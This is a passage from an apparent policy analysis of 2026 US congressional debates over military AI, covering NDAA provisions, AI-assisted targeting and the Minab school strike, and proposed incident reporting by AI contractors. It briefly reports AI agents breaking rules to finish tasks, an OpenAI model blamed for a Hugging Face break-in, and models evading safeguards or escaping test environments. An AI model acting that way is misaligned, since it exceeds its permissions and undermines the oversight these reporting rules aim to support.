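| Updated policy that identifies responsible commanders (House) | Little delay in fielding, possibly slower decisions to strike |
| Reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities | Little delay, unless a report leads someone to halt a system |
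| Use of AI agents at scale and speed | Faster |
| Competition in AI procurement | Probably faster, because the Pentagon could replace a supplier more easily |

Of the provisions in this table, only the one on weapons is likely to slow fielding. The bill would probably speed the spread of the agents that worried Blumenthal, which might break rules to finish an office task. Incident reports would help the Pentagon learn from the agents' mistakes, but only after they happened. A member of Congress could sensibly vote for all five provisions, since administrative software and weapons carry different risks. But it would be misleading to present the whole bill as an answer to calls for slower military AI.

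It may be a long time before even a requirement that sounds strict delays anything. The NDAA for fiscal year 2026 contained nearly two dozen AI provisions, including one for a steering committee on advanced AI. Another directed the Pentagon to develop a standard method for assessing the AI models it uses, covering performance, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles. The Pentagon has until June 2027 to finish the method and until January 2028 to assess its major systems, by which time companies will have released several more generations of models.

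The law also defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year, and it excludes systems that the Pentagon uses only for research or testing. GenAI.mil easily qualifies, but a powerful model that forty analysts use on a classified network would not. Basumallik and colleagues point out that small groups may be running some of the most consequential systems, and they want Congress to ask how the Pentagon will assess systems with so few users.

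One provision of the 2026 law requires the Pentagon to write security standards for contractors that develop or host AI and, in doing so, to weigh the drawbacks of "slowing down" AI development and deployment against the benefit of reducing national security risks. Three weeks after the law took effect, Hegseth ranked speed above caution in his memo. The law lets him reach that conclusion about the security standards, but only after weighing both sides.

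The Pentagon's best-known complaint that summer about AI limits in Congress was Michael's criticism in June of a different bill, the House's defense spending measure. He would probably also dislike the Senate's text on autonomous weapons, because it would limit the discretion that he and the other reviewers now have. But his usual argument, that the military must be able to use software for all lawful purposes, does not work against a statute, because Congress would be deciding what the law should allow.

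### The votes, and the position in December 2026

The full House passed its NDAA on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. Democrats voted overwhelmingly against it and gave the war in Iran as their reason, according to Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. Adam Smith of Washington, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, argued that supporting anything in defense meant "de facto supporting this war." A week earlier, Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version for the same reason. We can therefore infer almost nothing from these votes about support for limits on military AI, though many of the people who wanted such limits were holding up the bill most likely to contain them.

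Relations between Congress and the Pentagon were already poor after a year that *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes as full of public disagreement. House Republicans then made the defense bill harder to pass by arranging to attach it to the SAVE America Act, which would tighten voter identification requirements. Senate Republican leaders said they did not have the votes to pass that act, and Trump had vowed to sign no other legislation until it reached his desk.

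In mid-October the Senate still had only its committee's text. Cooper and Burke (2026) compared that text with the bill the House had passed in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. On October 22 the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put AI guardrails into the NDAA. It is unclear whether negotiators had settled the AI provisions by early December. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades, often in December, so a late agreement would be normal.

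The final text could differ substantially from both committee versions. It could also override state AI laws. Republicans tried to add such a provision to the previous year's bill but dropped it shortly before passage. Such a provision would affect the companies more than the Pentagon, and it would remove existing AI rules while Jeffries was asking for new ones.

Senate Democrats have some leverage in the negotiations, because the bill normally needs 60 votes to advance and Republicans hold fewer seats than that. Democrats could ask for the Senate's language on human judgment in return for their votes. If the two chambers fail to agree before this Congress ends, the committees will have to start again, with Democrats in charge of the House.

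## The September hearing on AI targeting and the Minab school strike

On September 16, three days after Jeffries's interview, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of House members, held a hearing in Washington. It dealt with a problem that can remain even when human judgment is required, since a person's approval may mean little if software has already picked and ranked the targets. The commission can draw attention to a problem but has no legislative jurisdiction, so it could not amend the defense bill or send its own bill to the House floor. Its co-chairs, James McGovern, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Chris Smith, a New Jersey Republican, hosted the hearing, and McGovern gave opening remarks.

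The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, none of whom represented the Pentagon or an AI company: Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, and Joe Chapa of the Applied Ethics Center at the University of Massachusetts Boston.

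The witnesses' main warning was that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI increasingly finds and recommends targets and leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The concern covers software that only advises a person as well as weapons that choose targets themselves, but Directive 3000.09 governs only the weapons. The House committee's defense bill would extend the directive to target selection and mission planning, which a Hudson Institute analyst called a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

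Two of the witnesses' organizations had published their demands in June. A joint statement released by Amnesty International USA (2026) and included in the hearing record calls on companies and governments to stop providing AI "for use in the military kill chain," including software that generates targets. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks at the United Nations, calls for a moratorium on AI-based targeting and for limits on speed and scale. Both documents address how militaries use AI rather than how fast companies develop it.

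### How speed affects human review

Maven, Palantir's targeting software, grew out of a project the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The war with Iran began on February 28, the day after Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic passed. At the time, Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, was using Anthropic's Claude inside Maven.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used the two to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. They also cite a book about the program, *Project Maven*, which reports that the system has since increased the pace to 5,000 targets in a single day.

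Based on these numbers, the witnesses argued that software proposes targets much faster than analysts can find them. Unless the military adds reviewers as quickly as proposals increase, reviewers have less time to check each one. Eventually, the witnesses said, reviewers have time to read and approve a recommendation but not to question it.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the number of reviewers. A day has 86,400 seconds, so 1,000 targets in 24 hours means one every 86 seconds. If several teams work in parallel around the clock, each target can get 86 seconds multiplied by the number of teams. The table is only an illustration, because the number of reviewers is not public:

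| Teams on duty at any moment | Time per target at 1,000 a day | Time per target at 5,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 29 minutes |

A single team could not review that many targets properly. But 21 teams on duty at a time could spend half an hour on each of 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Even with three shifts a day, that is not a large number of teams for the US military. Reviewing 5,000 targets would take about 104 teams on duty. So the reported pace doesn't prove that officers were approving targets without proper review. To find out whether they were, Congress would need to know how many people were reviewing targets and what information they could see.

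The calculation also assumes that all the checking happened on the day. Planners may have examined many of the targets before the war, in which case reviewers had more time than the table suggests. But a check made months or years earlier can be out of date by the time of the strike.

The table also shows that the proposed "five-second rule" for AI weapons would do little if Congress applied it to target lists. One team reviewing 5,000 targets a day would have 17 seconds for each, so it would easily comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the group behind the rule, seems aware that weapons are only part of the problem. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), it argues that the most urgent issue is the spread of modern AI into many more military settings, rather than autonomy as such.

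More time won't help if the reviewer trusts the machine too much. People tend to defer to a computer's suggestions, a well-documented effect called automation bias. Kane and Chaudhry think language models make it worse by writing articulate recommendations with precise coordinates and a neat order of priority. The precision can mislead reviewers, since a coordinate may be correct to the meter and still belong to a school. Reviewers might notice this if they see the underlying image and its date, but probably not from a summary alone.

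Approval has reportedly become a formality in another military. +972 Magazine, an outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, investigated Israel's use of AI to choose targets in Gaza and found, according to Responsible Statecraft, that approval had shrunk to "a few seconds of rubber-stamping." The Israeli military says its analysts must check each target independently. The case makes the witnesses' fear more plausible, but it is not evidence of what Central Command's officers did.

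The Pentagon has also been cutting the staff who work on protecting civilians. Amnesty International USA accuses the administration of shrinking and defunding the offices meant to reduce civilian harm. The administration also wanted to close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which develops training and doctrine, but a defense official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Congress would have to change the law first (*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*). These staff train and advise the people who approve individual strikes, and that work should matter more as the number of targets rises.

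### The strike on the school

On the first day of the war, US forces bombed the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports at least 157 dead, including 120 schoolchildren and at least 26 staff, and at least 95 wounded. Amnesty counts 156 dead, also including 120 children. Early reports were higher. Iranian state media said the strike killed at least 168 children, according to a CNN story carried by KTVZ, and American outlets gave a total of around 175. The later counts are probably better because they separate the children from the staff and agree on the number of children.

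President Trump initially blamed Iran for the school strike, then said he didn't "know enough about it." On March 11 the New York Times reported that Pentagon investigators had preliminarily concluded that US forces were responsible. Common Dreams, citing the Times, reported that the military made a targeting mistake while striking an adjacent Iranian base that had once included the school building.

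American officials confirmed that AI helped analysts process intelligence and identify potential targets in Iran, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026). They were describing the campaign in general, and whether AI had any part in choosing the school was still unconfirmed when the Independent covered the issue, in a story Newswav reposted as *Concerns raised over US military ‘using AI’ in Iran war*. By July, Opinio Juris was citing reports that AI systems had played a role. In November, Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* described press reports, sourced to US officials, that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

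### Old intelligence, human error and AI error

These explanations are compatible, but they would call for different remedies.

Outdated intelligence is the best-supported explanation for the strike. If the military's records still showed the building as part of the base, a human analyst or an AI program could have made the same mistake. Banning AI from targeting would not correct the records. Someone would have to compare old entries with recent images, which software might do well.

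But a bad record does not excuse the people who relied on it. Amnesty investigated the strike from outside. Amnesty International USA argues that the Pentagon had far better intelligence, so it should have found and verified the same information and called off the attack. If officers also ignored warnings, as the press reports claim, human error is a large part of the explanation. People can make this kind of mistake without AI. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for another building, attacked it and killed 42 people.

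The legal rules on precautions in attack require the people who plan a strike to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. A commander who has decided to hit 1,000 targets in a day can say that a longer check was not feasible, but the only reason would be the pace the military chose. The United States picked the date of its attack on Iran, so it would be hard to argue that it had no time to check a building beside a known base.

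AI error would mean that the software itself went wrong, for example by labeling the school as a barracks or by giving an old entry a high priority without flagging its age. Nobody has published evidence of either. The "over-reliance on AI" in the press reports means that people trusted the software more than they should have. That is a human failing, though the software's design and the pace of the work can encourage it.

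Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault in the Minab strike, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). That may be true, but the Pentagon holds the evidence that would settle it. Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that a human makes the final decision. Amnesty accused him of shifting blame to an unnamed human. His claim not to know is believable, since a supplier may see little of how the military uses its model on classified networks. That limited view also makes it hard for a company to enforce its usage policy.

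Even the Pentagon may be unable to tell whether AI was used in the Minab strike. After reports that AI-enabled strikes had killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the department said it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. If Maven's records were no better in February 2026, investigators might find out who approved the strike but not where the target came from.

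Opinio Juris considers it too narrow to ask only whether an AI system mistook the school for a military target, and calls for examining the whole system of data, software and staff. This is reasonable, because an outdated record, a high-confidence ranking and a hurried officer can together cause an error that none would cause alone. But Congress still needs to know what failed. Better records, more reviewers and stricter software testing all take money and time, and lawmakers can't otherwise tell which would have saved the school.

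### What lawmakers asked, and what the Pentagon has released

Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth the day after the Times's report. According to Common Dreams, they asked whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. If so, they asked, "did a human verify the accuracy of this target?" They also asked at what point people review AI's work.

Senator Mark Kelly raised similar questions at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, asking Pentagon officials, including Major General Steven Marks, whether AI was part of targeting decisions in Iran and how far people were involved before a strike (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Presses on AI-Enabled Drone Strikes and Human Oversight*). In April, a group of senators wrote to Hegseth about civilian harm in the war (Office of Senator Luján, 2026).

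Hegseth gave a general answer when he testified to the same committee on April 30. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," he said. "AI is not making lethal decisions." He did not say in those remarks how the school became a target. According to CNN, the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where they can use AI in the kill chain.

His answer does not address the objection that witnesses made in September, which was that a person can make the final decision and still add very little to it. That objection does not depend on AI firing missiles by itself.

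By July the senators were asking the Pentagon and Central Command for an unclassified account of the strike and a plan to prevent another, with a deadline of July 20, according to Modern Action's *Senators are pressing the Pentagon to release findings* (2026). Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by November 26, almost nine months after the strike.

Some delay is normal, since investigators have to interview witnesses and protect intelligence sources. But the military published a long, redacted report on the Kunduz attack within seven months. If the Pentagon has evidence that Maven worked properly in Minab, it has a strong reason to release at least a summary, because the strike has become the main example for people who want AI out of targeting.

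Some members of Congress have turned to legislation. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) reviewed the Senate's efforts in July and found that important gaps remained in how they would protect civilians. But Congress cannot learn what happened in Minab by passing a bill. The armed services committees would have to use their power to demand documents, and the Lantos Commission's hearing could only encourage them to do so.

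### The case for faster targeting

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has made the military's case for using AI. In remarks broadcast by Democracy Now!, he said AI lets leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" and does in seconds work that used to take hours or days. He also promised that humans will always decide what to shoot and when.

Speed can save lives in war. A mobile missile launcher may stay in one place for only a few minutes, and if analysts take an hour to confirm it, the crew can fire and drive away. The missile may hit a base or an apartment block. Faster intelligence work can also give commanders more time to think, if they use it that way. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* reports proponents' claim that AI can reduce the mental burden on commanders and improve their view of the battlefield.

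American forces also expect to be attacked by autonomous systems. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned that such systems will hunt military formations and that the US military must adapt, Military Times reported on the day of the hearing. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, doubts that a targeting system built for fighting insurgents would be much use against a country like China, given the pace and scale of such a war, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. A rule requiring long deliberation over every target could leave US forces unable to defend themselves.

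In May, the Associated Press found military leaders urging caution. Their doubts are harder for the Pentagon to dismiss than Amnesty's, because they want the military to win and would have to use the systems in combat. Kane and Chaudhry, who support faster adoption, also give a military reason for care, which is that operators learn to distrust a model when nobody has worked out how it fails, and then stop using it.

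The argument for speed is much weaker for buildings than for mobile launchers, because buildings don't move. Planners can check a fixed target before a war starts, and they can usually postpone a strike by an hour and lose only surprise. The military could therefore reserve its fastest process for targets that move or are about to fire, and require a recent image and a second reviewer for buildings, especially those near homes and schools.

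## Proposals to make AI contractors report to the Pentagon

Amodei said he did not know whether Claude had played a part in the Minab strike. The Pentagon, by contrast, knows how it uses the models it buys, but it often does not know how companies build and secure them. Some senators want to require the companies to give the Pentagon this information. Their proposal would not slow down the companies or the military.

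The main bill is the 18-page Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, sponsored by Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat. Explaining the bill to Vincent, who reported on it on October 8, Banks said adversaries were working "to steal our most sensitive technology," while Gillibrand said the Pentagon was moving toward deploying very powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place." One reporting system could address both concerns, since the company that knows who can copy a model is also the first to know when the model acts in unintended ways.

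### What the bill would require

The defense secretary would have 180 days to write the reporting rules, which would cover companies that have Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more and meet some further conditions. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies, so the sponsors clearly have such companies in mind. The rules would need to specify whether a contract counts at its ceiling or at what the Pentagon has spent. A model can also reach the military inside another company's product, as Claude did inside Palantir's Maven, and it is unclear whether the model's developer would have to report in that case.

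A covered company would have to describe its security measures and say who has access to its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The company would have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete. If someone stole the weights, the company would have to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering the theft. It would have seven days to report a serious flaw in a model or worrying behavior by one.

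The rule on behavior comes closest to Blumenthal's concern because it covers models that evade safeguards or act without being prompted. If it had been in force in July, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the Hugging Face break-in. The Pentagon might still have waited a while for that report, because several days passed before anyone identified an OpenAI model as responsible, according to *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. The seven-day reporting period also starts only when the company discovers that the problem is "material," so a company that wants more time can take longer to reach that conclusion.

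The security guidance in the other half of the bill is voluntary, so a company could accurately report weak security every 90 days and never improve it.

It is unclear what penalties, if any, the bill sets for late or missing reports. The Pentagon could probably use the usual remedies for a broken contract, such as withholding payment or ending the deal. The certifications would add some legal risk, because a contractor that knowingly lies to the government to get paid can be liable for triple damages under the False Claims Act. But the Pentagon spent much of 2026 replacing Anthropic, and it may not want to risk losing another supplier by punishing it for late reports.

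As Vincent describes it, the bill would not require the Pentagon to read a report before using a model. Hegseth's order to deploy new models within 30 days of release could remain unchanged.

### From Gillibrand's June bill to the defense bill

Gillibrand had proposed much stricter rules on June 2 in the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026). The bill contained the same 72-hour and seven-day deadlines but also put duties on the Pentagon. According to her office's press release, it would have barred AI from replacing accountable human judgment in decisions to use force or detain people. A very senior official would have had to approve "high-consequence" AI, including software that supports lethal targeting, in writing before the military deployed it. PolicyRisk's *S4656*, a summary by a bill-tracking service, adds that the defense secretary would have had to notify the armed services committees of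 incidents within seven days. The summary lists no cosponsors.

On the same day, Trump ordered the rapid deployment of AI against threats to the United States, Defense One (2026) reported.

Less than two weeks later, the contractor rules appeared in the Senate committee's version of the yearly defense bill (NDAA). Section 1634 of the June 15 text, in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), is titled "Insider threat reporting and voluntary guidance for large artificial intelligence contractors." Banks discussed such a provision on television, in Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, and was particularly concerned about Chinese nationals who work at American AI companies. The October bill is probably this section, or something close to it, introduced separately. The sponsors had a reason to do that, because the defense bill was stuck. On July 14 the Senate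 voted 50 to 46 to take it up, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784*, short of the 60 votes it needed.

The duties on companies won a Republican sponsor, but the October bill as reported leaves out the duties on the Pentagon. Gillibrand did not have to give up the Pentagon duties entirely, because the committee's text has separate sections on human oversight of force and on reviewing autonomous weapons. But a senator can now support the contractor reports without voting for any limit on the military.

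In June, Representative Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican, offered a milder amendment that would have the Pentagon issue guidance against spies and disloyal employees at AI contractors. Under the text, published as the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), no contractor would have to adopt any of the guidance. The amendment has no $100 million threshold, so the guidance would also cover smaller companies. It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment.

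Negotiators had not finished the defense bill by November 2, when industry groups were still lobbying to attach an unrelated cybersecurity law to it, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. It is unclear whether Section 1634 was still in the draft in early December, or whether the separate bill had made any progress. The reporting requirement is more likely to become law through the defense bill. If either bill becomes law in late December, the reporting rules would be due around the end of June 2027.

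### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Congress had already created an AI Futures Steering Committee in the NDAA for fiscal year 2026 to prepare the Pentagon for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee.

The committee owes Congress a report by January 31, 2027. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it must include a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing advanced AI, a forecast of where the technology is heading, and an analysis of how such systems would affect military networks and operations. The committee must also assess what adversaries are doing and propose guardrails that prevent misuse and keep people making the decisions. The report is quite close to the risk assessment that Blumenthal said the Pentagon was avoiding,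 and Congress had asked for it nine months before he spoke.

The Pentagon had to set up the committee by April 1, 2026. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by the end of June that it existed or had met, but the law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either. The committee's most important deadline, for its report, hasn't passed yet.

The report may be thin, though. The committee has to meet only once every three months, so it may meet three or four times before the deadline. It has no staff or budget of its own. Its members already have large jobs and could hand the work to subordinates who can write a report but can't settle a disagreement between offices. One member, Emil Michael, is supposed to help judge the likelihood of predictions he dismissed in September as a "doom loop." The committee continues until the end of 2027 but doesn't have to report to Congress again after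 January, so lawmakers would have to keep asking what it is doing.

Banks began making requests in March with a two-page letter to Hegseth. He suggested that the committee identify the most influential people in Chinese AI, examine China's security practices and study how someone might sabotage a frontier model, according to Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026). He reminded Hegseth that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had caught much of the national security community "by surprise" in 2025. Basumallik and colleagues report that he also requested a briefing for congressional staff within 60 days, which would have been by early May. It is unclear whether the Pentagon gave one.

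Banks accepts the Pentagon's view that the United States is in a race with China, and most of his questions in March were about China. But he also appears to worry about what American models might do. He told Hegseth that many experts expect AI to match or surpass people soon at AI research. In June he asked the administration to consider self-improving AI in its voluntary testing of new models, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026). In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, he raised the oversight of models that companies have built but not released.

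### Warner's questions to the companies

On March 25, Mark Warner and five other Senate Democrats, including Gillibrand, wrote to six AI companies, according to *Gillibrand, Colleagues Press For Answers On AI Companies’ Engagements With DOD* (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026). The letters released by Senator Warner's office (2026) contain nine questions and give the companies nine days to answer. The senators complained that Hegseth's January strategy was "conspicuously silent" on governance. They conceded that setting binding rules is ultimately Congress's job, but thought the companies could reasonably insist on safeguards in the meantime.

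The senators asked whether a company had trained or tested its models to conduct lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight or to carry out bulk surveillance of Americans, and if so, they wanted the results. They also asked whether the contract required a person "on the loop" when the military uses force autonomously. That is a fairly modest standard, since a person on the loop supervises the system and can step in but doesn't have to approve the action first, as a person "in the loop" does.

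The senators also asked two questions about secrecy. They wanted to know whether engineers with security clearances could warn company leaders who lacked them about misuse, and whether any contract kept the company from notifying Congress. Amodei's ignorance about Minab three months later suggests that the first question was a good one. It is hard for a company to keep its promises about acceptable use if the people who see how the military uses its model cannot tell its leaders.

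Companies did not have to answer the six senators' letter, and it is unclear how many did. The Banks-Gillibrand bill would require answers, but mostly to different questions, since it reportedly covers security and model behavior, not surveillance or whether a contract requires human supervision. Companies would also send those answers to the Pentagon, whereas answers to Warner's questions would have gone to Congress.

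### The White House accord

The administration has its own measure, a set of voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies and President Trump signed on September 29, 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of any kind. The accord is therefore not specifically about the systems that Sanders wants to ban.

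On December 3 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The auditors would presumably check the companies' internal controls against minimum standards that are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the hiring deadline.

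| | Banks-Gillibrand bill | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Proposed | Signed, first deadlines weeks away |
| Companies | Those with Pentagon AI deals of $100 million or more | The companies that agree to it |
| Main duties | Regular certifications and prompt reports of incidents | Safety teams, outside auditors, internal controls |
| Who examines the company | The company reports on itself | An auditor the company hires |
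| Who can enforce it | The Pentagon, through its contracts | Nobody, as a legal matter |
| Covers the Pentagon's own use of models | No | No |

The accord is stronger than the bill in one way because an auditor may find what a company has overlooked or would rather not disclose. The administration can also press a company that breaks a voluntary promise. After the White House blocked two Anthropic models in June, a company may take a promise to the president more seriously than a minor legal duty.

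But that kind of pressure depends on what the president cares about at the time, and a company can't know in advance what will trigger it. Senator Gillibrand and four other Democrats made a similar complaint in August about the administration's voluntary reviews of new models. *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Gillibrand's office, calls the government's standards for judging a model's risk opaque.

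The six companies also only partly overlap with the Pentagon's suppliers. Vincent notes that in May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks. Four of them, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, are among the six in the December announcement; the other four are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Oracle and Reflection.

Neither measure would show how an officer used a model to choose a target, or whether an office had tested an agent before giving it access to records. A company may be unable to report these things if it can't see into the classified network where its model runs. Other proposals would apply to the Pentagon itself. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, from the law firm Wiley, describes a House draft that would put one official in charge of tracking AI incidents in the department and protect troops, civilian employees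 and contractors who come forward. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee, the Senate version of the defense bill would require the Pentagon to keep a central record of incidents and write security standards for its own AI agents. These provisions matter more to concerns about Minab and runaway agents than the bill with the better-known sponsors does.

### Would reporting drive suppliers away?

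Businesses usually object that every condition on a defense contract gives companies a reason not to sign. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) makes this case about a different provision, which would restrict stock buybacks by defense contractors. The Chamber warned that "punitive strings" would discourage the companies the Pentagon hopes to attract and could push some out of defense work. Pentagon officials made much the same argument in June about AI restrictions in the House spending bill.

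The argument that new requirements would drive companies away from Pentagon work is weaker against reporting than against limits on buybacks. Limiting buybacks costs shareholders money, while reports take staff time, which a company with a $100 million contract can spare. Existing rules already give defense contractors 72 hours to report many cyberattacks on their systems. According to the law firm Freshfields, the security standards that the 2026 NDAA ordered for AI contractors must also cover "incident reporting procedures," so companies should expect some reporting duty even if the bill fails. Eight companies signed up for classified work in May after seeing the Pentagon blacklist Anthropic, so having to file a report every 90 days probably won't deter them. In their March letters, Warner and his colleagues were more worried about the Pentagon's own conduct. They wrote that its "any lawful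 use" standard exposes companies to legal uncertainty and damage to their reputations, and that Hegseth seemed to have blacklisted Anthropic to intimidate others who might want safeguards.

Companies do have more specific reasons to worry. A list of everyone with access to a model's weights would be very useful to a foreign spy, and the Pentagon would have to protect it. A company that promptly reports a flaw also gives the Pentagon a reason to buy from a competitor that looks less hard for flaws. Banks's interest in Chinese nationals creates another risk. Many of the best AI researchers in the United States come from China, and a company that expects questions about them may stop hiring them, which would make it harder for the United States to stay ahead of China.

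Some of this depends on what companies get in return. According to Senator Banks's office (2026), Google praised a separate bill from Banks and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, that would protect AI companies from antitrust suits when they share information about threats, including loss of control over AI. So at least one large supplier is willing to talk about such problems when the law protects it. The Banks-Gillibrand bill would be easier to accept, and might produce franker reports, if it barred the Pentagon from punishing companies for flaws they found and disclosed themselves.

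### Is reporting too weak?

The opposite objection, that the proposals ask too little of the companies, is harder to answer. The companies would decide which problems are material, describe their own security and choose whether to follow the guidance. On October 14, less than a week after Vincent's article, Johnson (2026) reported in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* that Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, had urged the administration to go further. They wanted mandatory safety standards and independent testing of models, including for whether they can escape from a closed test environment. Such tests can find a problem before an incident happens, while with reports alone the Pentagon would mostly learn about it afterward.

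One argument for the bill is that the Pentagon needs the reports before it can take better measures. Testers work faster when they know how a model has misbehaved before, and an Air Force office has complained that it can't see inside its suppliers' models. That is a good reason to pass the bill, but someone would have to use the information. The Pentagon's responsible-AI office had three people in February, and Hegseth has told everyone else that speed comes first. The Pentagon could fail to act on a report that a model had evaded its safeguards while the model spread to another hundred thousand users.

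Congress could fix this by requiring the Pentagon to act on the most serious reports, for example by taking a model off classified networks until someone had examined the problem. That requirement could slow the military down, which Banks and Gillibrand have so far avoided asking for.

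## Does competition with China justify refusing to slow down?

The Banks-Gillibrand bill would leave the military's pace alone, and many of the Pentagon's critics agree that the United States is competing with China. But a country can be in a race and still have time to slow down. No official explained in September why this one has no such time. Meink's remark, Hegseth's January memo and testimony that Emil Michael gave in May together suggest an argument with four premises:

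1. AI will largely decide which country has the stronger military.
2. China is close behind the United States.
3. If the United States slowed down, China would not.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the accidents that a slowdown might prevent.

The argument holds only if all four premises are true. If China were five years behind, for example, American companies could pause for some months without losing much military advantage, even if the other three premises were true.

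### What a lead in AI is worth to the military

Michael gave the fullest version of this argument on May 19, when Senator Elissa Slotkin asked him what would happen if China won. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026), he first said China was stealing American models by copying them cheaply, and removing their safeguards so that it could use them as cyber, biological or chemical weapons. He also wanted American AI companies to help design weapons, because the Chinese Communist Party can order its own companies to do so. Finally, he expected AI to speed up Chinese spying.

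These are serious dangers, but they don't show how much a few months' lead is worth. The war with Iran showed that AI can help a military pick targets faster. But Iran is a much weaker opponent than China, and American forces would probably have had the advantage even with last year's models.

Some officials hold the stronger view that the first country to build a sufficiently powerful AI wins outright. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, has compared AI's capabilities to "digital nuclear weapons," The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. If they are right, even a week's delay could matter, but an AI that powerful would also do the most harm if it escaped control.

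If AI is more like other military technology, the advantage goes to whoever uses it well, which is not necessarily whoever has the best models. Michael told senators that the Pentagon's use of AI was "very nascent right now." *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Paul Damchik, an Army intelligence adviser, said in November that automated target recognition had proved itself but automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today." He thinks analysis is partly an art, so a better model may not be enough to automate it.

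Michael also said that after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, it blocked all updates to Claude and froze the code, while troops kept using the model in combat in the Iran war. He had a security reason, since a frozen model can't change in the middle of a battle. But for weeks at least, the US military fought with a model that nobody was allowed to improve, and Michael did not suggest that this had put it at a disadvantage.

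The military could therefore gain a good deal by learning to use the models it already has. That is a reason to avoid needless delays in adoption, but a weaker reason for companies to hurry with the next model.

China may be better or worse than the United States at using the AI it has. Lawmakers are looking at this question, since the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) devoted an annex of a November report to the Chinese developer Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. But the public estimates of the American lead compare models and don't measure how either military uses them.

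### How far behind China is

In August 2026, people in the Trump administration and elsewhere were worried about losing a lead over China estimated at about six months. American experts gave the New York Times a similar estimate, six months or less, and judged that China was probably years behind in making advanced chips.

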